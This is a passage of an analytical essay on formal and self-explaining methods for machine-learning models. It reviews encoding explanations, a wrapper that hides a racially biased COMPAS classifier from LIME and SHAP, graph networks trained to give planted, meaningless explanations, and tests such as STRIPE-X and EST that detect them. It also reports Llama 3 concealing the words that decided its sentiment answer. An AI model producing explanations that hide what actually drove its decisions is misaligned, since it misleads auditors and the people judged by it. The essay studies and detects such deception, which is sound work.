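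Their example has three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$, with a 10% chance of error. An explainer shows only $a$ when $c=1$ and only $b$ when $c=0$. Someone who sees $a$ and knows how the explainer chooses can predict the label with 90% accuracy, while someone who knows only the value of $a$ can be right 70% of the time, because half the time the label copies $b$. The other 20 points come from $c$, which the explainer never shows.

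Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. This is consistent with Hsia and colleagues' results because the proof applies to a version of the score based on the probability that EVAL-X gives the true label. Hsia and colleagues measured only whether EVAL-X's most probable label was correct, so a word that gives the true label a probability of 51% scores as well as one that gives it 99%. The proof also assumes that the explainer is free to find the best explanation. If an explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding explainer gets a better EVAL-X score than a non-encoding one that always shows $c$, since $c$ alone predicts the label no better than chance.

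Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\, I(E_v;\, y \mid \mathbf{x}_v = a) \,\big] .$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information between the selection and the label, measuring how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the selected values. For any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough $\alpha$ gives the encoding one a lower score. Puli and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$. They warn that trained networks must estimate both terms, and that a large $\alpha$ magnifies errors in the penalty estimate.

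One test of STRIPE-X used Llama 3, a language model, and reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama had to judge the film's sentiment and select all the words it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which determines which adjective applies to the film. Its explanations scored −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest score a non-encoding explanation can get.

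STRIPE-X detects this kind of concealment. But it measures whether the selected features predict the label, and two features that always agree in the data predict it equally well. An explainer that always shows one gets the same score as an explainer that always shows the other, whichever feature the model uses.

### A biased classifier that passes LIME and SHAP

An earlier wrapper hid discrimination instead of raising scores. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier for COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, that labelled African American defendants high-risk and all others low-risk. LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered copies of an input, most of which don't resemble real defendants. The wrapper used a detector to recognise these copies and classified them by an invented, irrelevant feature instead of race. LIME then ranked the irrelevant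 feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP stopped ranking race first for 84% of them. On real defendants, the version built to fool LIME always matched the unwrapped classifier's predictions, and the version built to fool SHAP matched them 91% of the time.

A formal proof would do better here. Suppose we copy a defendant's record, change only the race, and the detector accepts the copy as real. Changing race alone then reverses the prediction, so every minimal reason must include race. A solver can establish this from that one counterexample, whereas LIME and SHAP can miss it because they combine the results of many altered copies, most of which the detector recognizes as fake.

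### Outputs for people who do not exist

This protection depends on the detector accepting people who differ only in the forbidden feature. Suppose instead that a forbidden feature $x_1$ always equals a permitted feature $x_2$ in real data, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof that an explanation can hide a prohibited feature. A developer has a model that returns $x_1$. A solver would reject $\{x_2\}$ as an explanation of this model, so the developer wraps it:

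```
if x1 = x2, return x1
otherwise return x2
```

The first line runs the original model on every real person, and the "otherwise" line applies only to people who do not exist. But the solver checks all four possible inputs, and the output always equals $x_2$. On (1,1), fixing $x_1$ at 1 does not guarantee the output, since (1,0) gives 0, so $\{x_2\}$ is the only minimal reason. This explanation is correct and minimal, but it no longer includes the forbidden feature, $x_1$.

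By changing the "otherwise" line, the developer can produce other explanations for the same real person:

| If $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ | Function computed | Minimal reasons on (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| return $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $\{x_1\}$ |
| return $x_2$ | $x_2$ | $\{x_2\}$ |
| return 1 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ |
| return 0 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ |

All four programs treat any given real person the same way. The features in the proof depend entirely on a line of code that runs only in tests, just as the scores reported by Hsia and colleagues depended on the wrapper's outputs for text fragments.

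One could object that $\{x_2\}$ is a fair description of the wrapped program, since the program does compute $x_2$. Its first line applies only when the features are equal, so we could replace "return $x_1$" there with "return $x_2$" without changing any output. This is the same problem as with P and Q. The table adds another problem, because its four programs compute four different functions that we could not tell apart by watching them decide about real people.

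The same thing can happen even when the developer is honest. If a network learns only from data in which $x_1 = x_2$, no training example corrects its outputs where the two differ. These outputs are by-products of its design and random starting weights, but a proof that covers all inputs may depend on them.

### Restricting the proof to possible inputs

An obvious response is to ignore impossible inputs. Let $C(\mathbf{x})$ be a constraint that holds for every input that can occur. A set $S$ is then sufficient for class $c$ on the input $\mathbf{v}$ if

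$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(C(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c .$$

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) describes checking only feasible inputs as the established way to take constraints into account. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require that reasons not depend on a classifier's outputs for impossible inputs. Under this rule, the four programs in the table must have the same reasons, so the developer gains nothing by editing the "otherwise" line.

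The calculation is hardly more difficult than before. Gorji and Rubin show that one can treat every impossible input as if the classifier put it in class $c$, then search for minimal reasons in the usual way. No impossible input can then be a counterexample. If we assigned these inputs to the other class instead, each could be a counterexample, and the reasons would be as long as possible.

Constraints also make reasons shorter. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "A and not B" can be shortened to "A". Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extracted such rules from data automatically, for instance that every husband is married. On a census dataset, letting the solver use these rules shrank the smallest reasons for a neural network's predictions from an average of 7.51 features to 3.00, and those for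 boosted trees from 5.02 to 2.84.

The same rules make contrastive explanations longer but more realistic. Yu and colleagues describe a separated man whom a model classifies as a low earner. Without the rules, the explanation is that changing his marital status alone would change the prediction. But his relationship is also recorded as "not in family", and under one of the extracted rules, a man with that entry cannot be married. With the rules, the explanation therefore requires both entries to change.

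But this also makes features that always agree interchangeable. If only inputs with $x_1 = x_2$ count, then $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are both minimal reasons on (1,1) for all four programs. Gorji and Rubin call such reasons constraint-equivalent, because they cover the same possible inputs. They would pick one arbitrarily, but a developer who wanted to hide a program's use of $x_1$ would pick $\{x_2\}$.

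An auditor who applies Darwiche and Hirth's test to all inputs correctly finds that the program "return $x_1$" is biased, but the developer can pass the test by adding the wrapper. If the auditor restricts the test to possible inputs, the wrapper makes no difference, but even the unwrapped program passes, because $\{x_2\}$ is a reason that contains no forbidden feature.

Constraints can also produce reasons that have little to do with how the classifier reached its output. Yu and colleagues give the example of a majority vote in which $a$ and $b$ vote yes and $c$ votes no. Without constraints, the only minimal reason for the result is $\{a,b\}$. If we add the constraint that whenever $c$ votes no, both of the others vote yes, then $\{c\}$ is also a minimal reason for the yes result, although $c$ voted against it. Gorji and Rubin found a similar case with a decision tree that classifies whether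 X has won a game of noughts and crosses. On one board, X has filled the top row, but with the rules about taking turns as constraints, one reason for the tree's output is that three particular squares are empty and O holds a corner. They defend this reason as correct because O cannot have won and a board with empty squares is not a draw, but it is a deduction about the game that leaves out the winning row.

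Yu and colleagues partly remedy this with an algorithm that reports which rules an explanation relies on. It drops the rules one at a time and keeps those the explanation needs. Someone who reads that $c$ voted no, and that $a$ and $b$ always vote yes when $c$ votes no, can work out what happened. For the program "return $x_1$", the algorithm would report that $\{x_2\}$ relies on the rule $x_1 = x_2$, which should make an auditor suspicious. However, the algorithm has to consider inputs that break a rule to tell whether the rule is needed, and the developer controls the outputs for those inputs. For the wrapped program, it would report that $\{x_2\}$ relies on no rule.

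I think the case for constraints is strong when they hold by definition. A date has exactly one month, so an explanation that depends on the model's output for a date in both March and June is useless. The case is weaker for regularities that just happen to hold in the data. Yu and colleagues extracted roughly 2,000 rules per dataset, and each rule held for about 99% of the test cases on average. An auditor should also ask for all the constraint-equivalent reasons instead of one, so that $\{x_1\}$ appears next to $\{x_2\}$. She would then know that the forbidden feature could account for the decision, though not whether it did.

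The difference matters when a regularity breaks. Suppose a bank uses the program "return $x_1$" and, relying on the rule $x_1 = x_2$, tells its customers that $x_2 = 1$ is enough for a loan. The program will refuse any applicant with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0$.

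## Graph networks trained to give small explanations

In the cases so far, a separate method explained a trained model. Some networks instead produce an explanation as a step in making each prediction, and their training directly rewards small explanations. Many of these networks work on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using the lists of neighbouring nodes, and combines the results into a prediction about the whole graph.

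A self-explaining GNN has two parts. The extractor $q$ reads the whole graph $G$ and selects a subgraph $R$, which contains some of the nodes and edges. The classifier $f$ then makes the prediction from $R$ alone, so the complete network computes

$$g(G) = f(q(G)) .$$

The user sees $R$ as the explanation. A post-hoc method has to work out what a finished model relied on, but here $R$ is the classifier's only input, so the classifier cannot rely on anything else. This does not necessarily solve the problem of P and Q, because the extractor has read the whole graph and $R$ does not show how the extractor chose it.

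### Why the training favours tiny subgraphs

If nothing limited the size of $R$, the extractor could pass on the whole graph. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The extractor gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the penalty grows with the scores. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, one common loss becomes

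$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\frac{|R|}{|G|} ,$$

where $|R|$ and $|G|$ count the nodes or edges and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. GSAT, a popular self-explaining GNN, has a penalty based on information theory, but this also reduces to a constant times $|R|$. Among equally accurate networks, the one with the smallest explanations has the lowest loss.

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) work out which explanations such losses favour. They assume that the network is always right, that all its scores are 0 or 1, and that the classifier would label any graph correctly, including a fragment. The loss is then lowest exactly when every explanation is what they call a trivial explanation, which is a smallest subgraph $R$ of $G$ that gets the same prediction as $G$ when the network receives $R$ alone.

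A minimal sufficient reason has to pass a harder test. For graphs, Azzolin and colleagues require that

$$\text{for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G: \quad g(R') = g(G) ,$$

and that no smaller part of $R$ has this property. In other words, we can delete anything outside $R$, in any combination, without changing the prediction. A trivial explanation only has to survive the deletion of everything outside $R$ at once. Both definitions are narrower than the one for features, because they allow deletions but no additions.

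### One edge of a triangle

Suppose classifier A outputs yes exactly when a graph has an edge, and classifier B outputs yes exactly when every node has an edge. Both output yes for a triangle and for a single edge with its two endpoints, but neither does for any smaller subgraph. Each of the triangle's edges is therefore a trivial explanation for both classifiers.

A single edge is also a minimal sufficient reason for A, but not for B, because if we put back the third node without its edges, that node is isolated and B outputs no. B's minimal sufficient reasons are the pairs of edges, since any two edges of a triangle reach all three nodes.

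Azzolin and colleagues prove that A and B have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, not just the triangle. If both output yes, the trivial explanations are the graph's single edges. If both output no, the graph has no edges, and each single node is a trivial explanation. P and Q computed the same function, so no explanation based on outputs could tell them apart. A and B compute different functions, but we still could not tell them apart from all of these trivial explanations, whereas their minimal sufficient reasons for the triangle are enough to distinguish them.

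Trivial explanations can also point to the wrong part of a graph. Suppose a graph has three nodes and a single edge between nodes 1 and 2. B outputs no because node 3 is isolated. But any node taken on its own is isolated, so B outputs no for it too, and node 1 is as good a trivial explanation as node 3.

Trivial explanations are sound for one important class of tasks, those that ask whether a graph contains a certain pattern, or motif, such as a ring or a star. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if the graph contains the motif, every trivial explanation is also a minimal sufficient reason. The smallest subgraph that gets the answer "yes" is a copy of the motif, and that copy remains however much of the rest of the graph we put back. (This would fail for a pattern defined partly by missing edges, if the subgraph could leave out edges between its own nodes.) If the motif is absent, the explanation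 is correct but uninformative. Deleting parts of a graph cannot create a ring, so any single atom is a sufficient reason for the answer "no ring".

### Sufficient but not necessary

Tests of faithfulness for GNNs often ask for more than sufficiency. They also ask whether the explanation is necessary, meaning that the prediction changes when we alter the explanation itself. Let $s$ be the probability that a random change outside $R$ alters the prediction, and $t$ the probability that a random change to $R$ does. Azzolin and colleagues use the scores

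$$\text{Suf} = e^{-s}, \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-t}, \qquad \text{Faith} = \frac{2\,\text{Suf}\cdot\text{Nec}}{\text{Suf}+\text{Nec}} .$$

A single edge of the triangle is a provably sufficient explanation for A and is as small as possible, but it gets the worst possible faithfulness score. Changes to the other edges never alter A's output, so $s = 0$ and sufficiency is 1, the maximum. If we delete the edge itself, the other two remain and A still outputs yes, so $t = 0$, and necessity and the faithfulness score are both 0. Only an explanation that contains all three edges scores above zero.

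In general, an explanation's necessity is above zero exactly when it shares at least one element with every minimal sufficient reason. By the argument that links reasons and contrasts, this means it contains a contrastive explanation. The reason $\{x_1\}$ for "$x_1$ or $x_2$" on the input (1,1) also has zero necessity, because $x_2$ keeps the output at 1 when $x_1$ changes.

An edge can score zero and still correctly describe the computation. A program could compute A by going through a list of edges and stopping at the first one it finds. That edge would be the only one the program had read, but it would still score zero, because the score measures whether the outputs depend on that particular edge, and any other edge would have produced the same outputs.

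Keeping an explanation small therefore conflicts with making it score well on necessity, because the training loss favours one edge and the necessity score favours all of them. Minimal sufficient reasons can also be too large to read. For B, each one must include an edge at every node, so a minimal sufficient reason for a 100-node graph has at least 50 edges.

### A count of red and blue nodes hidden in a green one

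The theorem about trivial explanations assumed that the classifier would label any fragment correctly, but training does not enforce this. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show what can happen without this assumption. In their artificial dataset RBGV, each graph has red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node that are not connected to anything. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph has exactly one green and one violet node, so these two nodes carry no information about the label. Yet the following network is always right:

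$$q(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad f(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The extractor does all the counting and encodes the answer in the color of the node it passes to the classifier. A user who sees the green node highlighted would conclude that green nodes are evidence for label 0. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. If we swap green and violet in both parts of the network, the predictions stay the same, but the green node "explains" label 1. The explanation is true of the classifier, which used only the green node, but it leaves out the counting that determined the prediction.

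This is label encoding by a trained extractor, and the training loss does not penalize it. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if every graph contains a set of nodes like green and violet, one for each class, then a network that uses them as a code can reach the lowest possible loss. The theorem covers five published designs, including GSAT.

We can see why from a graph with 60 red nodes, 40 blue ones, and the green and violet nodes, 102 in all. The size penalty above is $\lambda/102$ for the green node. It is $40\lambda/102$ for a minimal sufficient reason, which has to contain 40 red nodes because with fewer we could delete the other red nodes and leave a blue majority. A single red node has the same penalty as the green one, so the loss does not favour the node whose colour matters.

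Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to codes made of subgraphs larger than a single node. These subgraphs don't have to occur in every graph, as long as each graph contains one assigned to its class. If the subgraphs are no larger than the true explanations, the loss with the code is no higher than the loss with the true explanations.

### Explanations planted on purpose

To check that real networks can learn such codes, Azzolin and colleagues chose a meaningless explanation for each class and replaced the size penalty with a term that rewarded the extractor for selecting that explanation. They trained three designs, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, five times each. Besides RBGV, they used three datasets based on real data. MNISTsp contains pictures of handwritten digits converted into graphs of small patches. MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations. SST2P contains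 short texts labelled as positive or negative. The researchers added one comma and one full stop to each text as unconnected nodes.

The table lists the results for GSAT, DIR and SMGNN in that order. The F1 score measures how closely the explanations matched the planted ones on correctly classified graphs.

| Dataset | Planted explanation | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, planted (%) | F1 (%) |
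|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | green or violet node | 100 / 99.8 / 100 | 99.1 / 99.8 / 100 | 99.7 / 99.4 / 99.6 |
| MNISTsp | two background patches whose position gives the digit | 94.7 / 41.8 / 89.9 | 93.8 / 94.7 / 95.3 | 93.6 / 96.3 / 94.9 |
| MUTAG | hydrogen or carbon atoms | 80.6 / 76.1 / 79.2 | 79.6 / 77.5 / 78.2 | 95.0 / 92.6 / 94.9 |
| SST2P | comma or full stop | 84.0 / 84.3 / 83.1 | 82.6 / 82.3 / 82.8 | 97.2 / 95.8 / 59.2 |

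The networks lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. DIR had done badly on the digits after ordinary training, and its accuracy there more than doubled, which suggests that a code can make the task easier to learn. The one poor match, for SMGNN on SST2P, came from test texts shorter than the training texts. On texts like those in training, the F1 score was 96.5%.

A planted explanation can also be convincing. In another experiment, the researchers coloured two corner patches of each digit picture so that the colour revealed the digit, and treated the colour as a protected attribute. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and the patches around it. Both networks classified almost every picture correctly, and their explanations matched the intended ones at an F1 score of 99%. But when the researchers swapped the colour for that of a different digit, accuracy fell to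 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. This is fairwashing by self-explaining networks, because anyone who saw only the explanations would have thought that the networks ignored the corners.

### Which tests rejected them

Azzolin and colleagues then used the planted explanations to check how well sufficiency and necessity tests detect bad explanations. They allowed up to 50 changes per graph. A sufficiency test changed the rest of the graph and rejected the explanation if any change altered the prediction. A necessity test changed the explanation itself and rejected it if any change left the prediction the same. Since every planted explanation was uninformative by design, a good test should have rejected nearly all of them. Each range below covers the three network designs.

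| Test | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything except the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Swap the rest for that of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The older tests fail on the graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes. If we delete everything except the green node, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, so the extractor still selects green and the prediction stays at 0. The green node therefore counts as sufficient. If we delete only the green node, the classifier no longer receives its code and the prediction changes, so the green node also counts as necessary. By contrast, the single edge of the triangle scored zero for necessity, even though it was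 a correct explanation. Deleting edges does not help here because the label depends only on the numbers of nodes.

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is the researchers' own proposal. It looks for the largest change in the prediction over all graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(G),\, g(G')\big) ,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. This is the condition for a sufficient reason, turned into a score. Since the number of such graphs is usually enormous, the program tries a random sample. It always keeps the explanation, and keeps each other node, and then each remaining edge, with a probability of one half.

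EST can miss obvious cases because it samples at random. For a network that counts perfectly, a random half of our 60 red and 40 blue nodes has a blue majority only 1.8% of the time, so 50 attempts have about a 59% chance of exposing the green node. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, 50 attempts have less than a 0.1% chance. Deleting all the red nodes would expose it in both cases. When the researchers allowed 1,000 attempts for GSAT on RBGV, EST's rejection rate rose to only about 65%. A solver that searched for a counterexample would do much better on this function, though not necessarily on a large trained network.

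On MUTAG, swapping the rest of the graph caught slightly more planted explanations than EST did. But the swapping test also rejected many good explanations. It rejected 76–93% of those from networks trained on RBGV to highlight all the relevant nodes, while EST rejected 1%. EST rejected only 51–54% of the explanations that hid a network's use of the coloured corners.

EST can still reject a good explanation if the network handles partial graphs badly. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceived user. More fundamentally, EST cannot detect explanations that contain too much, since the whole graph always passes. Even an exhaustive version would accept some uninformative explanations. If all the nodes besides the green one are red, no deletion can produce a blue majority, so the green node is a sufficient reason for label 0, as is any other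 node.

### Codes that nobody planted

Degenerate explanations also appeared without an attacker. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs in the usual way, but adjusted some settings to favour small explanations. On RBGV, for example, they let DIR keep 1% of each graph instead of 50%, and it still reached 98% accuracy. In one run, it highlighted the violet node for label 0 and usually a single blue node for label 1.

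On the digits, SMGNN classified 86.8% of the pictures correctly but highlighted background patches, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On SST2P, DIR could keep 10% of each text. In the run the researchers examined, it chose the comma and the full stop for negative texts and often words like "and" or "it" for positive ones.

GSAT ran with its ordinary settings. On RBGV, it mostly highlighted one red node for label 0 and one blue node for label 1, which are the trivial explanations that theory predicts. EST rejected 59% of them. This is reasonable, since one red node does not show that the network compares two totals. On the digits, GSAT highlighted the digit and some background, and EST rejected only 2.4%. On SST2P, GSAT highlighted the entire text, which EST never rejects.

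So the theorem describes a possible result of training, not a guaranteed one. SMGNN learned a code for the digits, where the researchers had made its size penalty 100 times stronger. On SST2P, with its ordinary settings, it highlighted emotional words, and EST rejected just 4.3% of its explanations. A developer could not have seen this difference from the accuracy. The stronger penalty probably made codes more common, but the paper doesn't report EST results for the same design and dataset with both the ordinary and the stronger penalty, so we can't tell by how much.

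The remedies proposed for text do not transfer easily to graphs. EVAL-X and STRIPE-X learn from randomly masked inputs. Azzolin and colleagues point out that removing random nodes can change the majority colour, so the original label may be wrong for the remaining graph.

Another option is to allow explanations that aren't subgraphs. In the 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues add a simple linear rule alongside the self-explaining GNN, and the combined network learns how much to use each. On the task of telling whether red or blue nodes were more frequent, the network relied on the rule and was right every time. Removing the rule cut its accuracy to 50%, while removing the subgraph part made almost no difference. The researchers could read the correct comparison of red and blue from the rule's weights. For tasks about motifs, the network used the subgraph part, which could still learn a code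 because its design and loss were unchanged.

### Networks that output their own sufficient reasons

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) applies a similar idea to images and text. It proves that for neural networks, even finding a sufficient set within a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of features, is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Partly for this reason, Bassan, Eliav and Gur train the network to produce a small sufficient set itself, a method they call sufficient subset training.

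The network has two outputs. One, $h_1$, is the usual prediction, and the other, $h_2$, gives each feature a score between 0 and 1. The explanation $S$ consists of the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the network then processes the input again with the features in $S$ unchanged and the others replaced by new values $\mathbf{z}$. The loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}} .$$

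$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the error of the prediction from the full input. $L_{\text{faith}}$ measures how far the prediction from the altered input is from the class the network predicted for the full input. $L_{\text{card}}$ is the sum of the feature scores, and minimizing it keeps the explanation small. Unlike the classifier in a self-explaining GNN, this network makes its real predictions from the full input.

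Bassan and colleagues replace the other features with a fixed value (black pixels, or the token that BERT uses for a missing word), random values, or values from an adversarial attack, which searches for a small change that alters the prediction. The table shows how often the prediction stayed the same under the kind of replacement used in training. IMDB is a dataset of film reviews, and SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by how their meanings are related.

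| Dataset | Replacement | Share of features in the explanation | Prediction unchanged | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | attack | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| MNIST digits | random | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST digits | black | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | attack | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | attack | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
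| IMDB | missing-word token | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| IMDB | random | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
| SNLI | missing-word token | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | random | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |

On MNIST, the method produced an explanation in about a millionth of a second, while SIS, a post-hoc method, took 4.34 seconds and returned slightly larger sets. But SIS was explaining ordinary networks, so the smaller sets may reflect a change in the network rather than a better search for reasons. None of these sets comes with a proof, because an attack can fail to change the prediction even when some other change would succeed.

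The smallest sets may also explain very little. At 1.42% of the input, they contain about 11 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture. The attack could shift the other pixels by at most 0.12, so the digit remained visible. A network that resists such small changes would keep its answer even if no pixels were fixed, so almost any 11 pixels would pass the test. When Bassan and colleagues blacked out everything outside these sets, the prediction survived in only 11.82% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The sets trained with random values, which also stayed close to the original picture, did no better, at 8.16%. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to how unusual the mostly black pictures are. That may be part of the reason, but the result is also consistent with a network that relies on pixels outside the explanation to recognize the digit.

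Training can even make an arbitrary explanation sufficient. When the researchers reduced the weight $\xi$ on explanation size almost to zero in the version with black pixels, the explanations settled at about half of the pixels. The researchers believe that the feature scores started randomly on either side of 0.5 and hardly changed. If so, the pixels were selected at random, and the explanations passed the sufficiency test because the network could classify digits from those pixels.

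These networks could also use the code of the green and violet nodes. Suppose every review contains a comma and a full stop. The network could learn to select the comma for positive reviews and the full stop for negative ones, and to predict the label from the selected token whenever the missing-word token fills the rest of the text. Its predictions from full reviews would be as good as before, $L_{\text{faith}}$ would be close to zero, and each explanation would contain a single token. Under Bassan and colleagues' definition for fixed replacements, the comma would be a sufficient reason. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper to treat fragments differently from full texts, but here ordinary training could produce the same behaviour.

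The published results do not suggest anything so extreme, since the explanations for reviews contain 29% to 50% of the words, far more than a code would need. But on SNLI, the sets trained with the missing-word token preserved the prediction in 95.88% of cases when that token replaced the other words, and in only 44.81% when random words did. Guessing among the three possible answers would match the prediction about 33% of the time. Much of the sets' sufficiency therefore depended on the replacement used in training. An auditor could test for a code by keeping the selected words and replacing the rest with text from a real example of another class. If the explanation for a positive review were only a comma, the model would no longer predict "positive" once the rest of the text came from a negative review.

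## Explanations verified over a network's internal parts

The explanations so far have consisted mostly of parts of the input. These can reveal little about the steps between input and output, as P and Q showed. Software can also prove statements about the values inside a network. Researchers have done this for networks that compare images with stored examples and, more recently, for circuits.

### One explanation for two penguins

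A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with pieces of training images. In ProtoPNet, the original design, an encoder $f$ turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. The network also stores prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind taken from training images. It computes each prototype's similarity to every region and keeps the highest value as that prototype's activation. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations. The explanation shows the user a fixed number of the most active prototypes, often ten. Many researchers call such networks interpretable by design because these comparisons are a step in the prediction.

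Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2026) show in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that two images can share an explanation of this kind and still get different predictions. Their example has two classes of penguin and five prototypes. They chose the prototype names in the table, since a real network's prototypes have no labels.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
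|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network outputs "royal penguin". Image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the output is "emperor penguin". If the network shows only the most active prototype, the explanation for both is "royal beak, 8".

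### Sufficient reasons over similarity scores

Soria and colleagues therefore carry the idea of a sufficient set over to the network's internal values, which researchers call latent. Let $E$ be a set of these values for the image $\mathbf{v}$, and let $\phi_E(f(\mathbf{x}), f(\mathbf{v}))$ mean that another image $\mathbf{x}$ meets the condition that $E$ expresses. Then $E$ is an abductive latent explanation for class $c$ if

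$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \phi_E(f(\mathbf{x}), f(\mathbf{v})) \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c .$$

The simplest way to find such an explanation is to list prototypes from the highest activation down until the class is certain. Every unlisted activation must then lie between zero and the lowest listed one. Because the class scores are weighted sums, the software only needs to check one worst case for each rival class. It sets each unlisted activation to its maximum if that helps the rival, and to zero otherwise.

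For image 1, if we list only the royal beak, with its activation of 8, the other four activations can be anything up to 8, and in the worst case emperor beats royal by 216 to 120. If we add the neck patch, with its activation of 3, the remaining three can be at most 3, and royal wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81. So "royal beak 8, neck patch 3, everything else at most 3" guarantees the prediction.

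This explanation is correct, but it doesn't show well where the royal penguin's 115 points came from. It includes the neck patch because the patch limits the other activations, even though the patch contributed no points and is evidence for an emperor penguin. The yellow crests contributed 30 points but are missing from the explanation. The weighted sum better shows how the last layer reached its score.

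Soria and colleagues' two other methods list pairs, each consisting of an image region and a prototype. They use the fact that the prototypes' positions are known. If $d$ is distance, $\mathbf{z}$ is a region's vector and $\mathbf{p}_1$ and $\mathbf{p}_2$ are prototypes, the triangle inequality gives

$$|d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{p}_1) - d(\mathbf{p}_1,\mathbf{p}_2)| \ \le\ d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{p}_2)\ \le\ d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{p}_1) + d(\mathbf{p}_1,\mathbf{p}_2) ,$$

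so a region's distance from one prototype limits its distance from all the others. The third method draws a sphere around each listed prototype. The region's vector must lie where these spheres meet, and the method encloses that intersection in a smaller sphere. Both methods add pairs until the class is certain and then try to remove them one at a time. None of the three needs a solver, but all rely on bounds that may be loose. As with FAME, the results are minimal only relative to those bounds.

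### Hundreds of prototypes for one bird

The explanations were very long. The table gives averages for the first method, which lists prototypes, and for the triangle method, which lists pairs.

| Dataset | Prototypes listed | Pairs listed | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.4 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 5,072 | 992 | 31,634 |
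| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 3,755 | 749 | 18,130 |
| CUB200 birds | 239.3 | 10,653 | 671 | 98,000 |

The bird network has 2,000 prototypes and divides each image into 49 regions, which makes 98,000 prototype-region pairs. For misclassified birds, the explanation contained every pair. On some of the high-resolution datasets, the sphere method did not finish within two days.

In *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of this work that used a different bird network, Soria, Chihani and colleagues needed 427 prototypes on average and found that the usual ten were never enough. They conclude that practically all of ProtoPNet's own explanations are misleading, and that the long explanations reflect a flaw in the networks rather than the method. That seems largely right, though the bounds are probably also partly responsible. The worst case for a rival class may combine activations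 that no image could produce, and the explanation still has to rule it out.

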